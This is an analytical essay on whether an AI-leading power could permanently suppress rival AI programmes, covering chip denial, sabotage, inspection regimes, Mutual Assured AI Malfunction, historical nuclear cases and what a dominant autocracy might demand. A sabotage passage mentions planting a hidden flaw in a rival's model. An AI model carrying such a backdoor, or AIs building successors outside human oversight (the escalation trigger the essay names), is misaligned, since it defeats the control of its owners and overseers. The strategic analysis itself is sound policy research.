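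Deterrence can also fail slowly, without any attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is useful only if it has AI of its own. According to the paper, China could use the time to improve its forces faster than the United States could find ways around them. Russia, with almost no AI industry, could keep its warheads and still become economically irrelevant, until it collapsed as the Soviet Union did. If the United States, Britain and France lost the race by a year or two, their position would be much more like China's than Russia's, because they would still have researchers, chips and working models. That would change if the leader could also stop their AI programmes, for instance by sabotage, and prevent them from restarting, which would leave them closer to Russia's position.

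## Whether a leading power could stop rival AI programmes for good

Premise 2 would hold for much longer if the leader could shut down its rivals' AI programmes and keep them shut. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert views, describes this idea as the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, the first state with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) could stop all other AI programmes by threat or force, and its dominance would then be permanent.

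Delaying one rival for two years might take a single successful operation. Preventing every rival for ever means succeeding against each of them, year after year. Suppose ten countries could build a competing programme, and the leader has a 99% chance of holding each one back in any given year. Its chance of holding all ten back for fifty years is

0.99^(10 × 50) ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. This is a little unfair to the leader, because it treats a single escape as the end. If the leader finds a secret programme after a year and closes it, it has lost very little. The risk that matters is that a rival gets far enough, before anyone notices, to be safe from being stopped.

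### Five ways to hold a rival back

The mildest method is to deny rivals chips. The leader has to watch a few chip factories and a very large number of finished chips. The target doesn't have to agree, but it can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or learn to make its own. The United States has restricted China's supply since 2022, and China's models are still only four to eight months behind. An autocracy in the lead would find this method harder, because companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the supply chain. China could withhold minerals, but it could not cut those countries off from their own chips without seizing or destroying the factories.

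To sabotage a rival's best models, the leader must know which computers train them and break into those computers. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that this would do more than delay the rival. MIRI is a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Developers who notice tampering can go back to the last clean copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either. War games are weak evidence, since the players decide what works. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests a subtler attack: planting a hidden flaw in a rival's model, or merely claiming to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model for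 military work.

A leading power that wanted to bomb a rival's AI programme could easily locate it while frontier training takes place in enormous buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But the rival could rebuild, move underground or spread the work over many smaller sites. Chip factories are better targets because they take years to replace. A country with second-strike capability can threaten nuclear retaliation, however, so unless the leader had already found a way to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, it could safely bomb only countries that had none.

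Coerced inspection could be much more thorough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out what a strict system would involve:

- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under
- approval and monitoring for runs above 10²²
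- no more than 16 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites
- inspectors with physical access to the chips
- a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence, checked partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it

This proposal is for an agreement led by the United States and China, in which both give up the same thing. If one country imposed it on the others, the others would have to let foreign inspectors see their industrial secrets and give up a technology that the leading country kept. They would have a strong reason to cheat. Germany cheated on the disarmament terms imposed after the First World War by secretly testing tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union. The Allied inspectors left in 1927, and nobody stopped Hitler when he rearmed openly in 1935.

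Direct rule makes a rival programme easiest to detect, because the occupier controls the police, the tax records and the power companies. It also demands the most of the occupier, which has to govern people who may resist or flee. In 1945 American soldiers destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines used in nuclear research, and the Allies banned such research in Japan and Germany. The bans worked but lasted about ten years at most. By then the Western powers wanted both countries as allies against the Soviet Union. A state that dominated the whole world would not need allies in the same way, though it might have other reasons to loosen its control.

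### Smaller sites every year

All these methods except direct rule become harder as the computers needed for dangerous AI get smaller. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They put many models and benchmarks on one scale of capability. Then they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to see how much capability extra compute buys. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then need, after three years,

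10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 5 × 10²³

That is already below the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The table starts from the 30,000 H100 chips that could do today's run in three months, and shows how many H100s would later be enough to repeat the result in three months. The threefold rate is an older estimate, which Scher and colleagues use. Ho and colleagues get the ninefold rate when they follow the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones.

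| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 140 | 40 |
| 5 | 120 | 4 | fewer than 1 |

At the sixfold rate, 140 chips would use roughly as much electricity as a large supermarket. After a little over four years, the 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring would be enough.

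Chips get cheaper too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold rate, this would cut the price of a $100 million training run to about $210,000 in three years.

These figures are uncertain. Across the three Llama families, improvement ranges from none to 50-fold a year, and with no improvement the problem disappears. The estimate also assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones. If many of the best methods only work well at large scale, as in Davidson's hypothetical example, a small secret site would gain less from them.

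The rate also comes from a period when many companies did research with a lot of computing power and often published their methods. A leader that shut down everyone else's research would slow the improvement outside its borders, perhaps drastically. Its own researchers would then be the main source of more efficient methods, and each leak would make its rivals harder to police. It could stop its own research too, but its AI would then stop improving.

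### Whether the leader can keep up

The usual reply is that the leader's monitoring improves too. AI could search every satellite picture, shipping record and intercepted message for small sites that human analysts would never have time to check. Suppose that 100,000 sites have enough computing power, ten of them are secretly training forbidden models, and the leader's AI catches 99% of offenders while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1,000 innocent sites along with the ten guilty ones. If the leader can send inspectors, a large agency could check them all in a week, but a leader that can only use missiles would have to bomb about 1,000 innocent sites to destroy the ten guilty ones. Better monitoring is therefore much more useful to a leader that already has access to the country.

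A second reply is that the leader only needs to keep its rivals far behind, not stop them from reaching today's level of AI. The figures from Ho and colleagues support this. On their scale, better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year if compute stays fixed, while the frontier had been rising by about 0.55 a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. So if the leader's compute kept growing and a rival's did not, the rival would fall behind by nearly half such a step every year, even if it had all the leader's algorithms. After ten years, the gap would have grown by more than four steps.

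This is a good reply as long as relative strength is what matters. But a weaker country may only need AI that is good enough for a particular purpose, such as hiding its missiles or securing its computers, and it could eventually build that with very few chips. The gap would also stop growing if the leader's compute stopped growing, and would begin to close if AI reached some limit. After that, keeping rivals far behind would require holding them below a fixed level for ever, which is the harder task that the reply was meant to avoid.

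### What happened with nuclear weapons

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from becoming the second. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control all dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and with penalties that no country could veto. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and the plan failed at the United Nations. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it agreed to international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking it outright.

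President Truman did neither. He had few bombs, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and the public had just been through a world war. American intelligence also thought there was more time. In July 1949 the CIA's best guess was that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

Truman's restraint is weak evidence of how an autocrat with far better weapons would act. A closer case is 1969, when Soviet officials sounded out Washington about an attack on China's nuclear sites, only five years after China tested its first bomb. The Soviet leaders did not attack, even though they had no voters to fear.

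Governments have been more willing to bomb countries that did not yet have a weapon. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Defeat in the 1991 war, followed by inspectors who could search almost anywhere, ended the programme. The United States was still not convinced that it was over, and in 2003 invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Some strikes have had lasting effects, however. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

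Iran is the newest case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian uranium-enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but never opened to the UN's nuclear inspectors. According to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026), the inspectors don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported in November that Iran had not let them back into the bombed sites either.

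The bombing did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?* reports that Iran has since raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90%, the level suited to weapons. So far the attacks have delayed an Iranian bomb, since Iran isn't known to have one. But outsiders now know less about its programme than before, which makes it harder to judge whether to strike again.

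Non-proliferation has done better overall than these cases suggest. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Much of this success came from persuasion. The United States promised to defend its allies, the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power, and most governments decided that they did not need a bomb. Countries that badly wanted one were harder to stop. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons after the treaty took effect in 1970, North Korea despite being poor and isolated. Non-proliferation has therefore kept the number of nuclear states low, but a country that wanted to be the only one would have failed to stop eight others.

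### How AI differs from the bomb

AI should be harder to suppress than nuclear weapons in some ways. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls sixfold every year, and the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. A trained model is also much easier to steal than uranium. Going without advanced AI might deprive a country of new medicines, much of its future income and the means to defend its computers, whereas going without nuclear weapons makes little difference to daily life. The leader could reduce these losses by selling access to its own models, but its customers would then depend on it, and the more foresighted ones would keep trying to build their own.

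Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons help the leader. Very few factories make the best chips, and a secret AI programme does not protect its owner straight away. Attacking North Korea became extremely dangerous once it had a few bombs, but a country that has secretly trained a model three years behind the leader's is still exposed, so the leader can discover the programme late and still act. This is probably the best reason to think a dominant power could suppress AI for longer than anyone has suppressed nuclear weapons. The argument fails if the country already has working nuclear weapons.

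### Sabotage before anyone wins

Weaker countries can use many of the same methods against the leader, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that they will.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each country would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI before it succeeded, so none would try. The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. The clearest trigger would be a large number of AIs designing their own successors without human help. To prevent uncontrolled escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what would provoke them, let each other inspect data centres, and avoid protecting the data centres so heavily that sabotage becomes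 impossible.

Critics of deterrence by sabotage mostly compare it with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI research becomes automated gradually, so no single day's progress would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that vague limits can also deter. They give the example that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. They also expect full automation to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

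Events since then fit the critics' view somewhat better. METR found that AI has already helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, and no government is known to have attacked an American data centre in response. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly say that their trigger is full automation, which has not happened yet, but critics had warned that AI would approach that point gradually, as it is doing now.

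Rivals also have to be able to see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and buildings but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A government could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or wrongly believe there had been one and start a needless conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to make the threat.

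The threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND observe that a country loses its AI project whether it gives it up or has it wrecked, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still helps, because the leader has to spend money on protection, may choose less alarming kinds of research, and reveals its intentions if it refuses to negotiate. They expect MAIM to last only for some years, until countries can verify an agreement, and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison seems right, but it also shows the drawbacks, since those efforts have required repeated attacks and Iran is now harder to inspect.

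The greatest danger is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so Beijing might decide sabotage was riskier than an American lead. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race itself, because a state that expects to lose its independence will consider desperate measures with or without a theory of deterrence. That is plausible, though a widely accepted theory could make those measures easier to justify.

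Delaney later put numbers on the argument, for the case in which the United States leads:

- a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that, if so, it attacks American AI effectively enough to cause at least six months' delay
- a 60% chance that the United States then backs down

Multiplied together, these give about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, and the delay could be as short as half a year.

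Delaney thinks similar reasoning applies if China leads. Democracies would then have to do the sabotage. According to the AI Frontiers article, Chinese laboratories would probably be much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so Western governments might see the data centres but not the research inside. But they and their allies control most of the chip supply. China has also long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, though nobody knows whether it would keep that promise if missiles hit its data centres.

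Some RAND analysts would rather avoid the threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets ahead. Resilience would also make it harder to suppress a programme permanently, because a country with spare chips, scattered data centres and well-protected copies of its models could start again after an attack.

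Anyone who argues that a leading power could permanently suppress rival AI programmes has to explain why sabotage would fail for the countries that are behind but later work for the winner. If data centres are easy to wreck, rivals can stop the leader before it dominates, but if they are hard to wreck, the leader would struggle to stop everyone else. A large lead in AI could shift this balance in the leader's favour, since a model that finds vulnerabilities in a rival's networks can also fix those in its owner's. The other countries would have to act before that happened, when the danger was still uncertain and an attack could start a war.

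## What a dominant autocracy would want from other states

Premise 3 is that a leader that had outgrown its rivals and could stop them from catching up would also want to control them. People who warn about losing the race describe what a victorious autocracy could do but say very little about what it would want. For someone in Canada or Japan, a victor that expects a say in their country's foreign policy is very different from one that sends a governor to run the country.

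### Six possible demands

The table lists what a dominant autocracy might ask for, roughly from mild to severe. The last column shows whether voters could still remove their own rulers in free and fair elections.

| Demand | Past example | Would democracy survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Deference in foreign policy | Finland's 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union | Yes |
| No rival AI | Limits on Finland's armed forces from 1947 | Yes, if the inspectors stick to AI |
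| Silence about the regime | Norway's 2016 statement on China | Yes, but in worse health |
| Economic tribute | Finland's reparations to the Soviet Union until 1952 | Usually |
| Friendly governments | Hungary after 1956 | No, or only on paper |
| Direct rule | The Baltic states under the Soviet Union | No |

The order is debatable. Heavy tribute would make people poorer than enforced silence would, but silence does more harm to democracy, because voters cannot judge a policy that newspapers are afraid to discuss. Dukalskis, in *Toward a Theory of Authoritarian Extraterritorial Image Management*, calls this practice extraterritorial image management, and China already does it to democracies. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo, China froze relations with Norway for six years. It resumed them after Norway stated that it would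 not support actions that undermined China's core interests, though Norwegians could still vote out the government that signed the statement.

Finland gave the Soviet Union much of what is on this list. The 1947 peace treaty limited its army to 34,400 soldiers and banned submarines and nuclear weapons. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* explains that the 1948 treaty required Finland to resist any Western attack on it or through its territory. The special relationship with Moscow also led to self-censorship in the press, according to the Inquirer's *In the Know*. In 1958 the Soviet Union withdrew its ambassador and halted trade talks because it disliked a new Finnish coalition, which resigned within months. The blog Observing Finland calls the long presidency of Urho Kekkonen semi-authoritarian, and parliament extended his term by four years in 1973 without an election. Even so, Finland remained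 a parliamentary democracy throughout, as Lawfare notes, and it still had its own working institutions when the Soviet Union collapsed.

One demand can also lead to another. A dominant autocracy that only wanted to prevent rival AI would need inspectors in every country capable of building it, and a friendly government would admit them more readily than a hostile one. If an opposition party promised to expel the inspectors, the autocracy would have a reason to keep that party out of office. It could end up controlling foreign elections even if it had no view on how other countries should be governed.

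### Reasons to demand a lot

A dominant autocracy might demand more from other states because it fears future rivals, but also because it fears that democracies abroad will inspire its own citizens. The political scientist John Owen, who has studied five centuries of states imposing governments on each other, argues in *The Ideas-Power Nexus* that suppressing a rival ideology in a neighbouring country can make rulers safer at home. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 fits this argument. The Czechoslovak leaders were communists and promised to stay in the Soviet alliance, but they had abolished censorship, and people in Ukraine or Poland might have wanted the same. An autocracy that ruled a billion people might similarly fear a free country whose language and television its citizens could understand.

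AI could also make occupation cheap. Military planners often assume that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that is

340,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 6.8 million

A rough rule of thumb for occupations calls for 20 soldiers per 1,000 residents, or about 6.8 million for the United States. China has about 2 million people in its armed forces, so it could not garrison the country even if every American missile vanished. If drones and automated surveillance allowed each soldier to do the work of twenty, the requirement would fall to 340,000. The factor of twenty is hypothetical, but a large enough factor would make direct rule feasible.

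Occupiers have needed local help as well as soldiers. *Imperial Designs, Empirical Dilemmas* argues that foreign state-builders rely on whatever institutions a country already has, which is why they succeeded in Germany and Japan and mostly failed in poorer countries. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, looks at the local elites who have to carry out the occupier's wishes and expect to suffer for it at home and abroad. He contrasts the Allied occupation of France from 1815 to 1818, which worked, with the American failure in Iraq. An autocracy whose AI could collect taxes and run ministries would depend much less on local elites (a later section covers replacing human enforcers at home).

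Even without AI, the evidence on state-building suggests that rich democracies would be easy to run once someone else took control, because they already have effective tax offices, police forces and population registers.

### Reasons to demand little

Most autocrats worry chiefly about keeping power at home, and a regime can be brutal to its own people without wanting anyone else's territory. Franco's government executed tens of thousands of Spaniards after the civil war but made no serious attempt to conquer other countries. Spain was too weak to conquer much, though, so his restraint is little evidence of how a dominant autocracy would behave. Conversely, Britain was giving more of its own men the vote while it conquered large parts of Africa.

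Ruling foreigners is also difficult, and even very aggressive regimes have avoided it where they could. When Germany occupied Denmark in 1940, it left the king, the parliament and the police in place, because this got it food and quiet with very little effort. The Danes even held a parliamentary election under occupation in March 1943. The arrangement broke down that August, after strikes and sabotage, when the Danish government refused German demands for harsher measures and stopped functioning. But Germany was fighting a world war at the time, and Hitler might have treated Denmark quite differently after winning it.

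AI would make conquest easier but also less rewarding. Past empires wanted workers, taxpayers and recruits. A state whose robots could replace all three would have little use for 340 million Americans, although it might still want their land, minerals and electricity. Ease alone would therefore not make occupation attractive. But a regime with another motive, such as fear, would no longer have a practical reason to stop short of it.

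### How powerful states have behaved

*The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (Owen, 2002) identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which one state used force to promote particular domestic institutions in another. Democracies, monarchies and communist states all did this, usually to promote their own system. Their targets tended to be strategically important and already unstable. A few states did it repeatedly. The practice was most common when ideological conflict was intense and great powers felt insecure. Imposing a friendly regime was a way to gain influence over a smaller state.

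This is fairly good news about a state with no equal, which should feel more secure than any of its predecessors. *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (Owen, 2011) also supports this view, arguing that long ideological contests fade when a state with one kind of regime clearly outperforms the others in wealth and power. An autocracy that won the AI race would have done so, and it could let the remaining democracies go on holding elections, much as republics today tolerate monarchies such as Tonga.

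Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, objects that a contest can be settled for one side and still frighten the other. After 1860 Britain's reforming constitutional monarchy was plainly doing best in Europe, but the Russian tsars were still so afraid of subversive ideas that they long resisted an alliance they badly needed with republican France. Haas is writing about the side with the less attractive system, and a victorious autocracy could still be that side despite having all the power. Its rulers would have far better weapons than the tsars had, but they might act like them if they suspected that their subjects would prefer to vote.

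Nearly all of Owen's cases involve states that had to worry about powerful rivals, so using them to predict how a state without any would behave is an extrapolation. Seva Gunitsky's work comes a little closer to that situation. *From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky, 2014) found that sudden changes in which great power is on top explain much of the spread of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century. The winner imposes its system by force, spreads it through trade and patronage, or inspires imitation. *Aftershocks*, his 2017 book on the same subject, says little about why some winners push harder than others, but he offers a rough answer in his reply to reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019). He says it depends on how constrained the leading state is and how threatened it feels, though his examples are all American.

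| Period | Constraints | Threats | American behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1918 | Considerable | Low | Little direct promotion of democracy |
| After 1945 | Fewer | High | Intense engagement |
| After 1991 | Very few | Low | Less intense engagement |
| After 2001 | Very few | High | Regime change by force |

The years after 1991 are the best modern case of a power with no equal, and on the whole the United States was relatively restrained. But the last row shows that even nineteen hijackers, working for a group with no country of its own, could make the strongest state in the world feel threatened enough to overthrow two governments. A dominant autocracy might react the same way to a secret data centre or a popular exile. The pattern comes from four periods in one democracy's history, so I would not put much weight on it, though it does concern the right kind of situation.

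Imitation could reduce the number of democracies even if the winner demanded nothing. Gunitsky thinks imitation was the main force behind the democratic wave after the First World War, and that it helped start the fascist wave of the 1930s. Governments that watched an autocracy win the AI race might conclude that the democracies had lost because they held elections.

He also notes that many new democracies slid back once the first enthusiasm had passed, whereas the autocratic waves he studied did not. Force kept the communist regimes in power, and foreign armies overthrew the fascist ones. If the winner had no equal, no foreign army could overthrow its dependent regimes, and they would last until the winner stopped supporting them, as Moscow did in 1989.

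The Soviet Union was an autocracy whose demands on weaker neighbours varied a good deal. According to Inference's *A Continent Divided*, a review of Norman Naimark's book on Stalin and post-war Europe, Naimark rejects the idea that Stalin had an immediate plan to impose the Soviet system on the continent. Stalin wanted security, above all against Germany. The Red Army left Austria without installing a communist government. A contributor to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXII-4* also reads Naimark's cases as evidence that Soviet policy depended heavily on circumstances. But Poland, Hungary and East Germany all became communist dictatorships, and Soviet troops put down an uprising in Hungary in 1956.

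Finland escaped a Soviet takeover, though the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Kimmo Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* says that by 1948 Stalin regretted not having occupied the country in 1944. Moscow mainly wanted a treaty, with an internal coup as its backup plan, and the Finns negotiated better terms than it had first intended. Service's simpler explanation, in *Putin only has himself to blame for the end of Finlandisation*, is that Stalin had suffered humiliating setbacks when he invaded Finland in 1939 and thought that doing it again would be more trouble than it was worth.

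If that is right, Finland is weaker evidence for limited aims than it looks. Stalin settled for deference partly because the Finns could inflict heavy losses on an invader and he did not yet have the bomb. A regime with millions of armed drones and no nuclear rival would not face the same constraints.

The examples of autocracies that had no equal nearby are much older. Ming China asked Korea for tribute and ceremonial deference and mostly let it govern itself. It also annexed Vietnam in 1407, but gave it up twenty years later after a long and expensive revolt. Rome had no equal around the Mediterranean after 146 BC and at first ruled much of the east through friendly kings. By AD 106 it had turned nearly all of their kingdoms into provinces. Neither state had anything like AI, but Rome's example suggests that a dominant state's first demands may be a poor guide to its final ones.

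### The argument about China

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) makes the best-known recent case that China's aims are limited. Its authors analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, concentrating on the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with anything abroad. In their view, it cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. They argue that its main claims, including Taiwan, go back at least to the nineteenth century, and that it is not trying to export its ideology.

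Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, reads the Communist Party's documents very differently. In his book *The Long Game*, he argues that China has a long-standing strategy to "displace the United States as world leader". According to ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*, Doshi found the party far more ambitious than most experts then believed.

The obvious weakness of the Kang study is that it measures what Chinese leaders say, which may differ from what they want. Gruffydd-Jones (2026) raises this objection in *Correspondence*, and it is hard to answer. Kang and colleagues reply that the government teaches the same message in primary schools, so it must at least be what the government wants its own people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* adds that repeating a message to 1.4 billion people constrains the government, because contradicting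 it later would be politically damaging. That may be true, but the damage is presumably smaller for a government that controls the news. A reader commenting on the same article notes that countries rarely announce that they want hegemony, so official Chinese statements would probably look much the same whether or not China wanted it.

Word counts can miss Beijing's attacks on the United States because it usually makes them through euphemisms rather than by naming the country, as Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall note in one of the letters collected in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Another passage in the letters says that even if China's goals have stayed the same, its clashes with neighbours show that it has become more willing to take risks as it has grown stronger.

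Kang and colleagues offer decent evidence against the view that ambition simply follows power. They find that China's claims did not grow even as its economy grew fourteenfold, from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

Several scholars fall between the two camps. Jessica Chen Weiss, in her 2019 essay *A World Safe for Autocracy?*, argued that Beijing wants to make the world safe for its own rule rather than to spread its system, and that this already helps other autocrats. Mastro (2018) thinks China wants to dominate the Indo-Pacific but not to take over America's global role, with its alliances and distant bases. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* asks which system China would even export, since its mixture of party rule and markets is far from orthodox communism.

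Weiss's view seems to fit China's behaviour best. In 2020, for example, Chinese diplomats in Canberra gave journalists a list of 14 grievances against Australia, including hostile coverage in the Australian media. This was a demand for silence from a democracy thousands of miles away, which is hard to call regional, but it fell far short of choosing Australia's government. On this evidence, a stronger China would probably ask most countries for deference and silence, and for a ban on rival AI if it feared one. Taiwan is the exception, because China wants sovereignty there, which would very likely end a democracy of 23 million people.

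But both camps are studying a country that the United States and its allies can still resist. Scobell and He's *Half right, all wrong* warns against judging China by its capabilities while ignoring its intentions, which is sensible advice about the China of 2026. The advice is harder to apply to a China with a decisive strategic advantage, because its intentions might change once it had that advantage. Its leadership might change too, and ChinaTalk observes that a China without communist rule would not necessarily be more restrained, citing Putin's Russia as a precedent.

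### Whether a leader could promise restraint

A leading state whose aims really were limited would want to convince other states of that, because a country that expects to lose its independence may start a war while it still can. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies this problem for the case in which the United States leads. It uses "trampling" to mean threatening another country's survival, and examines how a state could credibly promise not to do it.

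The model is a game between a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by m, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival doesn't, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample the rival. An aggressive leader gains V by trampling, and a restrained one gains nothing.

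The signal's value depends on when the leader pays for it. If it pays only when it breaks its promise, an aggressive leader gets V − m from trampling and 0 from holding back. It will therefore keep the promise only if

m ≥ V

If an aggressive leader makes a sacrifice m in advance, it gets V − m from trampling other states and −m from holding back. It loses m either way, so it still tramples them. A large sacrifice today, such as scrapping some missiles, therefore proves very little about whether the leader will hold back later. An aggressive leader would gladly make one to avoid a war until its AI was ready.

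Penalties for breaking the promise work better in principle, but they have to be enormous, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. World domination might be worth almost any amount of money, and AI could make the leader so rich that today's large fines would seem trivial. A bad reputation also isn't much of a punishment if no one is left who can refuse to deal with the leader.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which a sincere leader may change its mind or be replaced. If each new ruler has a 90% chance of honouring the promise, the chance that seven in a row honour it is about 48%.

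Some of their more speculative proposals try to get around this by making trampling physically difficult.

- The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely. The host would seize or destroy them if the leader attacked anyone.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or missiles that disable themselves when they enter another country's airspace.
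- A first strike could automatically cut the power to the leader's own military data centres.

All of these have weaknesses. The leader might seize the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. It might fake an attack that the weapons would detect as real. Most importantly, other countries would need to know that it had no secret AI systems or unrestricted weapons elsewhere, which would be very hard to prove. Patell and Guest admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept such limits today.

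An autocracy would have even more trouble. Many of their simpler proposals rely on American institutions, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and an autocrat faces no voters at all and can usually overrule or replace officials who object. Foreign inspectors would also find it harder to check a closed society. Keeping chips abroad depends less on the type of government, so it is probably the most useful of these ideas for an autocracy.

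Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, and the leader's promise would only have to hold until its rivals caught up. A leader that also banned rival AI would lose this benefit, because its rivals would never catch up and would have to trust it and all its successors indefinitely.

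## Whether AI surveillance can prevent revolt

An autocracy that no foreign rival could threaten might still fall to its own people. Premise 4 is that it wouldn't, and popular revolt is the threat that AI surveillance addresses most directly. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) counts how autocracies have ended since 1946. Protests brought down 16% of those that fell before 2001 and 23% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017, while the share brought down by coups dropped from about a third to about 9%.

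### Why revolts surprise rulers

Hardly anyone sees a successful revolt coming, including the people who lead it. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) collects examples. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall, and as late as December 1978 Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, did not expect his generation to live to see the revolution in Russia. Two days before the Tsar lost his throne, the Tsarina blamed the strikes in the capital on hooligans and wrote that "if the weather were very cold they would probably all stay home."

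Kuran's explanation is that people who dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person has a private opinion x, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and decides which side to support in public. If S is the share of people they expect to side with the opposition, they join it when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

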